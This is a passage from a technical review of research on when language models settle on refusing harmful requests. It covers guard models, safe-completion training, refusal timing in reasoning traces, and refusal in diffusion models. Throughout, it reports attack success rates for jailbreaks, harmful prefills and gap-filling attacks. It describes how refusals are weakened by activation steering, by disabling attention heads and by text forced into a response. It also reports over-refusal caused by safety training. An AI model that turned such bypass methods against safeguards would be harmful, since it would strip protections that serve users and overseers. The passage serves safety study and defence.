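A guard can flag a response before it turns harmful by judging the request, much as refusal probes predict the outcome from the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. Their first guard flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmful one in 13.9%. It never flagged only the safe one. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

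Training on matched pairs helped, but the guard that best caught harm partway through a response scored worse on standard benchmarks. An earlier version could also miss a harmful response that opened with one sentence of refusal, so a guard can apparently rely on the opening as heavily as the model it monitors does.

### Rewarding the whole output

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. This works badly for dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question.

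Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is safe-completion training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the final response $y$ to a request $x$ for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

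$$r(x,y)=h(x,y)\times s(x,y)$$

Suppose two responses share the same opening, a general overview of a sensitive subject. One stays general and scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. The other goes on to give dangerous instructions and scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. The difference in reward comes entirely from the text after the opening. In Young's terms, those later tokens carry harm information because they can still change the outcome. When the reward depends only on whether the model refused, the first few words usually determine the reward.

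A refusal can also be helpful under this scheme. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question begins "Sorry—I can't help", but then recommends safety standards and offers a checklist for suppliers.

OpenAI compared a model given safe-completion training with an otherwise matched model on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and had another model grade the responses. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Helpfulness rose on all three types of request, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. That gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

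Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was larger, but those models differ in much more than safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All of these results come from OpenAI. They compare whole responses, so they support the idea that later text matters but don't measure where in a response training changed the model's behavior.

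Rewarding the safety of the whole output isn't enough to move the decision away from the opening. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, using one reward for safety alone and another that also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. Without a reasoning trace before the answer, the results were:

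| Training | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

When trained only for safety, the model learned to refuse almost everything, since refusing is the easiest way to make the whole output safe. With the combined reward, it usually answered without refusing, so its safety depended more on what the answer contained. Disagreement among the judges was also almost 12 points higher for these answers, which suggests that safety is harder to assess when the model doesn't refuse.

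*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations to add explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals, deliberately without changing which requests it refuses.

GPT-5 reasons about the safety policy before it responds, and its fine-tuning examples teach it to choose the type of response during that reasoning. So even OpenAI's method may move the decision from the first response token to the reasoning before it, rather than leave it open until late in the answer.

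## When does a reasoning model decide whether to refuse?

GPT-5 is a reasoning model that writes a thinking trace before its answer, so position 1 is the first token of the trace. The "I'm sorry" that a user sees may come hundreds of tokens later. The decision to refuse could occur at the end of the prompt, at the first thinking token, in the body of the trace, in the last few tokens of the trace, or at the first token of the answer.

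Let $z$ be the trace and $q(x,z)$ the chance that the model refuses request $x$ after writing that trace. The overall chance of refusal is an average over all the traces the model might write:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,q(x,z)$$

The trace makes no difference to the outcome if $q$ is about the same for every likely trace, and it determines the outcome if $q$ is near 0 for some traces and near 1 for others. Even then, the first sentence of the trace may determine the outcome, in which case the deliberation that follows changes nothing.

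### Same request, different traces

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed compliance). They then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with that of answers sharing a trace:

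| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers sharing a trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would occur even if the trace had no effect. If one of 25 answers complies purely by chance, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within groups of five is only 0.08.

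Individual prompts give better evidence. For one request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five reasoning traces, and the researchers sampled ten answers from each. The model complied fully in all ten answers from two of the traces and refused in all ten from the other three. Chance would almost never produce this split, and the request was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the traces.

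*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of the trace from that of the model's activations. The researchers used the same Llama model and 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. When they shifted its activations away from refusal but kept its original trace, it complied with about 39% of the requests. Compliance was 70% with no trace and 94% when the model wrote a new trace under the shift. With the new trace but no shift, it was 48%. So the text of a trace can sustain or weaken a refusal, but doesn't fully account for it.

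In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether thinking improves the outcome. They used 2,500 difficult harmful prompts, most of them written as attacks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes.

Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same outcome with or without thinking. Where thinking changed the outcome, it mostly moved harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Thinking therefore didn't make any of the four models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. These models have at most 20 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the largest models.

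### How early the trace settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where in the trace the outcome becomes fixed. For each model, they selected 32 prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes fell sharply near the start of the trace, in many cases after a single sentence. For the identity theft request, answers averaged 0.00 over 15 runs when the trace opened by saying that "someone is asking me" how to do it, and 0.98 when it opened as though the model was trying to work out how someone might do it. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same openings gave 0.13 and 1.00. Among the examples in the paper, every opening that described a person asking scored 0.07 or less in the Llama model. Perhaps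 describing a person asking leads the model to judge a request rather than solve a problem.

In GPT-OSS-20B the variation fell more gradually, and training may explain the difference. The two R1 models learned to reason by imitating traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and their developers document no separate safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies, using reinforcement learning as well as examples. Imitation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation without making its decision depend on that text. But GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice as large as the R1 models, so this comparison doesn't establish that training is the cause.

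Ri and colleagues found that outcomes vary little once a model has written a fifth of its reasoning trace. They cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, sampled eight answers from each cut, and calculated $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is always the same. At the 20% cut, it averaged below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a refusal rate of 95% gives 0.19.

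This test doesn't fully support their conclusion that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. Many prompts have the same outcome whatever the trace says, so variation may have been low before the model started thinking. Variation could also be low at both 20% and 60% of the trace even if the model almost always refuses at the first point and almost always complies at the second. The models also appear to have answered immediately after each cut, so, as with the mathematics problems, the test may miss the effect of the remaining text. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model finish its trace.

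A second experiment by Ri and colleagues is more convincing. Three other language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace before the switch and 100 from just after it. In 71% to 92% of cases the refusal rate did not change significantly, and about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of answers already had the same outcome. So a model can raise or dismiss a safety concern in its trace with no visible effect on the answer, though samples of 100 would miss small effects. Of the switches with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the refusal rate in the same direction as the text, so real deliberation does seem to happen occasionally.

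### Reading a refusal from the activations

The other evidence on timing comes from activations. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. The token's identity predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end, much as in models without a thinking trace. The lowest AUROC, 0.84, is well below the 0.99 that Howard and colleagues found in those models, but Ri and colleagues used harder prompts.

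Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a late change instead. They used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal along the traces of well-aligned and poorly aligned reasoning models. In the poorly aligned models, the estimate for harmful requests rose, levelled off at a high value, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the trace. In the well-aligned models, it dropped little or not at all. Yin and colleagues concluded that the poorly aligned models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

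The drop in the probe's score is stronger evidence that the model will comply than the plateau is that it intends to refuse. The researchers trained the probe only at the last token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. At that token, a low score correctly signalled that the model was about to comply. The probe was not trained on positions in the middle of a trace, so a high score there may only mean that the subject is harmful.

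One of their experiments is also evidence against a last-moment change. When they cut the thinking short by inserting the closing marker early, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. If the marker alone triggered the change, it should have done so wherever it appeared. The body of the trace seems to have made these models more likely to comply, as thinking did in three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested.

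*Chain of Risk* (2026) tested fifteen reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each and rated the reasoning traces as more harmful, on average, than the final answers in every model. So reasoning models do not generally become less safe as they move from thinking to answering. But the study rated only the text, and a model can write harmful text while its activations still predict a refusal.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the start of the trace instead. They compared three R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families, scoring how strongly their activations point in directions associated with refusal. On harmful requests, the two kinds had partly similar scores while reading the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's fell. The gap between them grew by 189% of their average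 score in the Llama pair and by 100% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, but by only 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

This drop may reflect the model's next word more than its decision about whether to refuse. Unlike the chat models, the reasoning models nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. The researchers found the refusal directions by first picking out the network components that most influenced whether the next word was "Sure" or "I". A measure built this way might well fall whenever a model is about to write "Okay". The measure also fell for harmless requests in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

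*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows how easily detecting the answer a model is about to mention can be confused with detecting its final answer. The study gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The pattern reversed with a different model, task and type of probe, where the final answer was easier to predict than the upcoming candidate.

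A model's decision can't always be read before it starts reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. When the model didn't think first, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly at the end of the prompt (AUROC 0.997). When it did, the probe did little better than one based on the text alone until the end of the trace, where its AUROC rose to 0.976.

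### Changing the outcome at a chosen point

Several groups went beyond reading activations and changed something in the model or its trace.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Yin and colleagues looked for heads whose output lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, so these heads affect the outcome. But the researchers' formula scales a disabled head's output at every token, so the heads could have acted anywhere in the trace.

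Yamaguchi and colleagues' activation experiment has the same limitation. They removed a refusal direction from the activations, which increased compliance in all four models and typically lowered reasoning scores by 5% to 30%. A direction measured over the trace worked much better than one measured at the end of the prompt in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but slightly worse in the other three models. Since they removed each direction at every token, the comparison can't show where the model uses it.

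Yang, Yu and colleagues intervened only at the start of the trace. Forcing it to begin with the single word "Safety" cut the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. An eight-token sentence about thinking of safety first did slightly worse, at 24.6% and 10.5%. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token alone gave 15.0% and 7.4%. Intervening at the first token can clearly change the outcome, but this doesn't prove that the drop in their refusal score normally causes these models to comply, because a strong enough intervention may work even at a position where nothing had gone wrong.

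The outcome can also still change for a while after the first token. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) monitored the traces of models that reason about images and text, and inserted a short reminder to think safely when a step looked unsafe. Intervening only in the first one to three steps usually made the rest of the response safe. Reminders to think again that didn't mention safety failed, so the reminder's content matters. These results show that early correction is usually sufficient, but they don't show that late correction would fail, because the researchers didn't test withholding the reminder until later.

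### Why the four main studies disagree

| Study | Correlation only | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | None of the main results | Fixing or cutting the trace, forcing its first sentence, removing a refusal direction |
| Yin and colleagues | Refusal score along the trace | Disabling attention heads, cutting thinking short |
| Ri and colleagues | Probes at the end of the prompt and in the trace | Turning thinking off, sampling answers from cut traces |
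| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Refusal score at the first generated token | Forcing the first words, adding a refusal direction there |

Differences between the models tested explain only part of the studies' disagreement. Two of the studies include both Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and the study that reports an early drop and the one that reports a late drop both use the R1 models. In those models, one study's score is high for much of the trace, while the other's is low from the first token. The signal could fall, recover and fall again, but the two scores seem more likely to measure different things.

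Yamaguchi's and Ri's results can both be right if the request determines most outcomes and the opening of the trace determines many of the rest. A probe's AUROC compares different requests, while resampling compares different traces for the same request. Suppose that a model always refuses 45 of 100 requests, always complies with another 45, and refuses the last ten half the time, depending on the first sentence of its trace. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict most outcomes. For each of the last ten requests, though, it could only guess, because its input is the same on every run. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests like these ten.

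The remaining deliberation contributes more in some models than in others. It seems to contribute little in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GPT-OSS-20B is the best candidate for a model that decides during its reasoning whether to refuse, although most changes of direction in its traces had no significant effect on the answer.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture in decisions about whether to use a tool. A probe could often read the decision before the trace began. Shifting the activations along the same direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often contained a justification for the new choice. An early signal can thus be a cause of the outcome, but the size of its effect varies widely.

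### Using the drop to choose training data

Yin and colleagues used the late drop they found to choose examples for safety training. For each harmful request, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the trace from the score on the plateau. They then fine-tuned two R1 models on the 700 examples with the largest difference, out of a set of about 40,000.

Training on the 700 examples reduced the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen model. Training on the full set reduced it slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 2 to 2.5 points, compared with one point or less for the 700 examples.

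The smallest alternative selection had about 5,600 examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether 700 random ones would have worked as well. They might have, since STAR-1, a published set of 1,000 safety-reasoning examples, brings attack success on another set of requests below 1% in the same two models. The data selection can therefore work even if the probe's plateau is unrelated to an intention to refuse.

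### Training a single embedding at the start of the trace

*First Token Matters* goes on to train the model at one position only. The method, SafeToken, adds a new token to the vocabulary and places it after the user's request, immediately before the model starts to think. Like every token, it has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it to the network. Training adjusts this list, written $e$ below, and leaves all the model's own weights $\theta$ frozen:

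$$L(e)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,e,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is an example response, including its thinking trace. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, but training changes only that one embedding. Tokens throughout the response contribute to its gradient.

The researchers started the token's embedding from that of the word "Safety" and trained it on 1,000 examples prepared the same way as STAR-1, with a learning rate of 0.005 and eight examples per update. They made 15 passes through the data for R1-Distill-Llama-8B (about 1,900 updates) and 20 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (about 2,500). The embedding has 4,096 numbers in the first model and 3,584 in the second, and training takes minutes on one GPU. After training, the token follows every request, harmful or not, so it acts as a permanent prefill that no user could type.

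The table compares it with STAR-1, which trains all the model's weights on similar data. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the rest.

| Model and training | Direct requests, attack success | Jailbreaks, attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.3 | 50.8 | 5.2 | 69.9 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
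| with SafeToken | 2.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 66.0 | 26.7 | 42.9 |
| with STAR-1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 25.2 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 43.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.2 | 52.7 | 13.2 | 63.5 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| with SafeToken | 4.8 | 24.9 | 37.2 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 51.0 |
| with STAR-1 | 0.2 | 15.1 | 41.6 | 61.1 | 36.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 39.8 | 1.6 | 82.8 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| with SafeToken | 0.0 | 16.4 | 11.2 | 78.5 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
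| with STAR-1 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 44.8 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 42.9 |

A single embedding of a few thousand numbers, placed at one position, removes most of the model's compliance with direct harmful requests, almost as much as retraining the whole model does. It is clearly weaker against jailbreaks, which disguise the request or surround it with a misleading story. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that these attacks stop the model from recognising the harm, so the token has nothing to act on.

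The main drawback is over-refusal, which at least doubled in all three models and reached 37% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MMLU scores fell by two to four points. The AIME results mean little because that competition has only 30 problems, and the fall from 40.0% to 26.7% is a difference of four problems. Qwen3-8B's seven-point fall on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, amounts to about 15 questions, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

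Other safety methods for reasoning models have a similar drawback. Ri and colleagues applied nine of them, including STAR-1, to four models each. None of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Methods that inserted safety reminders into the reasoning trace also tended to reduce how often it switched between complying and refusing, so they produced more refusals without more deliberation.

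To check that position matters, Yang, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of embedding at the beginning of the prompt. Attack success on direct requests was 41.9% in the Llama model and 64.9% in the Qwen model, worse than with no token. But a token placed before the request has no access to information about it. An embedding trained at a later point in the trace would be a fairer test of whether the first position is special.

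## What happens in models that do not write from left to right?

In a left-to-right model, the first token in the text is also the first one the model generates. The experiments so far therefore can't show whether a refusal works because it comes first in the text or because the model generates it first. Experiments on diffusion language models can separate these two explanations, because these models can fill in a response in any order.

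In the common "masked" design, a diffusion model starts with a response of fixed length in which every position is blank. At each denoising step, the network predicts a token for every blank position, using the prompt and any text already on either side. The sampling program keeps some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, and discards the rest. Once it keeps a token, that token normally doesn't change.

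Suppose the program fixes one token per step, and $\sigma(k)$ is the position it fills at step $k$. The probability of filling the response in this way is:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{T}\pi\big(y_{\sigma(k)}\mid x,\,y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,y_{\sigma(k-1)}\big)$$

A left-to-right model fixes the token at position $k$ at step $k$, so $\sigma(k)=k$. A diffusion model could fix position 90 at step 2 and position 1 at step 50. When it fixes several tokens in one step, none of them can depend on the others.

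If position in the text matters, "Sorry" at position 1 should work even when the program sets it late. If timing matters, a refusal at position 90 should work as long as it is there from the start. Most of the tests use two open models from 2025, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

### Changing the order

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) measured the KL divergence between aligned and base versions of LLaDA while filling in harmful answers in three orders: left to right, most confident token first, and random. In all three, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. In random order, the earliest steps fill positions throughout the response, so the aligned model differed from the base model beyond the opening positions, as long as little harmful text was present. As with left-to-right models, some of the later decline would probably occur anyway.

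The order in which LLaDA wrote its response also made little difference to how often an attack worked. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded between 71% and 77% of the time in five different orders, including right to left.

### The same phrase at five positions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, placed a phrase in a blank 128-token response before the first denoising step, then let the model fill in the rest. They gave base models a refusal and aligned models a compliant phrase that announces a list of steps. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that ended in a harmful response:

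| Model and phrase | No phrase | Position 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66 | 11 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| LLaDA aligned, compliance | 1 | 94 | 72 | 51 | 38 | 30 |
| Dream aligned, compliance | 2 | 74 | 32 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The phrase is always present from the start of generation, so only its position varies. Position still matters, especially in Dream, where a compliant phrase in the second half has almost no effect. But in LLaDA, a phrase three quarters of the way through raises the rate from 1% to 30%, so the opening isn't the only part that matters. One such response opens with a refusal but gives instructions after the phrase.

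Some of the decline across each of the last two rows may be due to lack of space, since a phrase at position 96 leaves only about 25 tokens for harmful content after it.

Wang and colleagues varied the timing by fixing a single refusal word at one chosen step between 1 and 64. On 100 harmful requests, fixing the word at the earliest steps reduced the base models' harmful responses, but fixing it after step 8 made little difference. In the aligned models, the benefit disappeared by about steps 16 to 32. They conclude that the tokens fixed in the earliest steps have the most influence on safety. However, they fixed the word only when it was already the model's top prediction somewhere in the response, so the affected requests and the word's position could also vary with the step.

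*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by always inserting "Sorry" at position 1 and varying only the step at which it was inserted, from 1 to 32 out of 64. Earlier insertions reduced attack success more, and an early insertion reduced it by about 23 percentage points more than a midway one.

By the midway point, though, about half of the response already exists, and one word at the top can't do much about it. Timing probably matters because it determines how much other text is already fixed. (Young's variance argument also works with steps in place of positions, since it only needs tokens to arrive one at a time.)

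### Refusal words that never get fixed

Wang and colleagues then looked for refusal words that the model considers but doesn't use. They compared the aligned and base models' predictions over the first 8 steps and the first 8 positions, and gave each word $v$ in the vocabulary a score:

$$s(v)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)-\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\big]$$

The average covers harmful requests at those steps and positions. From the aligned model's 50 most probable words, they kept the ones with the highest scores, then dropped any that were also common in responses to harmless programming problems. LLaDA's list starts with "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", but also includes "but", "information" and "provide". Programming answers are a poor filter for words like the last three, which are common in harmless prose. Because the search covered only the early steps and opening positions, the list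 can't by itself show that refusal signals are concentrated there.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a word from the list was the top prediction at some point in the first 16 positions. The program fixed such a word in only 4% of the unsafe responses, compared with 98% of the safe ones. The signal lasted for an average of 7 steps in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones. The first figure is less striking because the list includes "but". Still, the difference in how long the signal lasts suggests that many unsafe responses come close to being refusals.

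The method they built on this involves no training. It changes the sampling program, which fixes a refusal word early when four conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- The step and the position are both among the first 8.
- The total probability of refusal words is above a threshold set from harmless prompts.
- That total exceeds the probability of compliant words such as "Sure" by at least 0.001.
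- A refusal word is among the model's ten most likely tokens.

Attack success fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set. Dream had the largest drop, from 26.5% to 12.8%, on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The attack in that test gives the model a partly written response with gaps to fill. On the plain HarmBench requests, LLaDA's rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3%. Scores on school mathematics and news classification fell by half a point or less, but neither test measures over-refusal.

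However, the starting rates are oddly low. The gap-filling attack succeeded against LLaDA on only 8% of JailbreakBench requests, while Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, report more than 80% for the same attack, model and requests, with the same type of classifier as judge. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, and the decoding rule may have been tested against a much weaker version of the attack.

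### Training refusals into the middle

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) make the seemingly opposite claim that the middle of a response matters most. They placed phrases in LLaDA's responses at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th and 160th tokens, and attacks succeeded more often the later the phrase appeared. When the phrase came first, the model often agreed at first but quickly went back to refusing.

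They also argue that attackers have little control over the middle of a response. They used an automated search for text to add to the request that would make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase at a chosen place. This worked for 33% of requests when the target position was the first token and for 2% when it was the thirtieth. So a defender can train refusals into a part of the response that an attacker can hardly reach. This applies only to attackers who are limited to writing prompts, since anyone who runs an open model can put text wherever they like.

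Their method, Middle-Token Safety Alignment (MOSA), defines the middle as tokens 20 to 60. Each training step takes a refusal sentence $s^+$ and a harmful continuation $s^-$. It finds where in that window the model considers each sentence most likely, and rewards the difference:

$$R=M(s^+)-M(s^-),\qquad M(s)=\max_k\sum_j\log\pi(y_{k+j-1}=s_j\mid x)$$

Here $k$ is the position where the sentence starts. Xie and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from the probabilities of prepared sentences, not from scoring complete responses as in RLHF. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original model. Every refusal sentence ends with an end-of-text token, so even a response that starts with harmful text should stop soon.

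They trained on 3,000 harmful questions, and trained a second model in the same way but with the reward applied to the first tokens. They then tested both against eight attacks on requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The attack columns average the eight success rates under the paper's own GPT-4.1 judge:

| LLaDA version | AdvBench attacks | HarmBench attacks | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) |
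|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 74% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Refusals at the start | 30% | 30% | 67.4 | 68.2 | 29.6 |
| Refusals in the middle (MOSA) | 7% | 8% | 68.3 | 65.9 | 30.4 |

Individual attacks against MOSA succeeded 3.6% to 14.7% of the time, and a second judge gave similar results. The two most successful attacks disguise what the request is for. Three attacks that Xie and colleagues redirected at the middle tokens succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time. The loss of ability looks small, with about four fewer coding problems solved out of 164.

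The comparison with refusals at the start is the best evidence that position matters in training, because the data and method were the same. But some of MOSA's advantage may come from incoherent answers, which don't count as successful attacks. Xie and colleagues observed that when a refusal appears in the middle of a compliant response, the text around it becomes incoherent.

### An independent test of MOSA

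Yamabe and Sakuma retrained LLaDA with MOSA and tested it on JailbreakBench against other attacks, where the training helped much less. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 27% for the request-rewriting attack, from 93% to 78% for one that hides the request in another task, and from 81% to 66% for one that builds up over a conversation.

They also started the model from responses in which some tokens of a harmful answer, scattered at random positions, were already in place. The table gives attack success rates by the approximate number of harmful tokens:

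| Training | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 2% | 17% | 44% | 69% | 89% | 97% |
| MOSA | 0% | 6% | 24% | 46% | 80% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning from blank responses | 2% | 7% | 22% | 49% | 77% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning from partly harmful responses | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 51% |

MOSA does about as well here as ordinary reinforcement learning that targets no position, so targeting the middle seems to have brought no extra benefit. (The two methods used different data and rewards, so this comparison is looser than Xie and colleagues'.) The last two rows differ only in whether training started from blank or partly harmful responses, which made a very large difference. The text already fixed in the responses during training mattered far more than which positions the model was trained on.

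Jeung and colleagues also trained without favouring any position. They blanked out random tokens in harmful answers and taught the model to predict the end-of-text token in every gap. LLaDA's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 70% to 2% under a harmful prefill, and from 83% to 1% under the gap-filling attack. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, whatever the order. However, LLaDA's compliance fell from 56% to 47% on 70 long, harmless requests that sound dangerous.

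### How the two claims fit together

In practice, diffusion models write nearly from left to right. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) counted how often the next token fixed was the leftmost one still blank. When the highest-confidence token was fixed first, this happened 73% of the time in LLaDA and 92% in Dream. LLaDA wrote its responses in blocks, which raises its figure. They attribute the pattern mainly to training text in which each part depends on what came before. Forcing a random order generally made the models much worse at mathematics.

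Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that a model with 100 billion parameters followed left-to-right order closely in mathematics, reasoning and code, but less closely in language understanding and agent tasks.

So in ordinary use, the model also settles middle tokens fairly late. In Xie and colleagues' placement test, however, the phrase was in the middle of the text before the model had written anything, so their result is compatible with the view that tokens fixed early matter most. MOSA is compatible with that view too. Yamabe and Sakuma point out that it trains from a blank response, so it changes what the model predicts for the middle at the very start of generation. When the model was under attack, Xie and colleagues saw the middle refusal appear within a few steps of a compliant opening, early enough that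 it could influence the text still to be written.

This doesn't explain why attack success on the same model rose with later placement in one study and fell in the other, but the difference in wording probably does. Wang and colleagues used one phrase throughout, while Xie and colleagues used simple agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a next step in the middle. When Yamabe and Sakuma inserted single words halfway through a response to one harmful request, words such as "Next" and "Finally" reduced the probability of a refusal more than "Sure" did. Even "mountain" reduced it considerably, perhaps because it rarely appears in refusals. A fair test would use the same phrase at every position and step, with equal room after it and the same amount of other text already fixed.

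The two papers also address different questions. Wang and colleagues ask which tokens most influence the outcome, while Xie and colleagues ask which influential tokens an attacker can't easily control. The answer to the first question could be the opening tokens, and the answer to the second could be the middle ones.

The answer may be different again for newer diffusion models. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes DiffusionGemma, a model with 25 billion parameters that refines blocks of 256 tokens at a time, so a whole refusal could fit in its first block. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) describes Sigma, which gradually removes noise from the numerical representations of tokens instead of filling in blanks. Such a model may have no single step at which a token becomes fixed, in which case researchers would have to measure how the chance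 of a harmful response changes as the noise is removed.

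## Can a model be trained to recover after a harmful start?

Left-to-right models can learn from partly harmful responses, as diffusion models did, but ordinary training data rarely contains responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore created synthetic ones.

### Safety recovery examples

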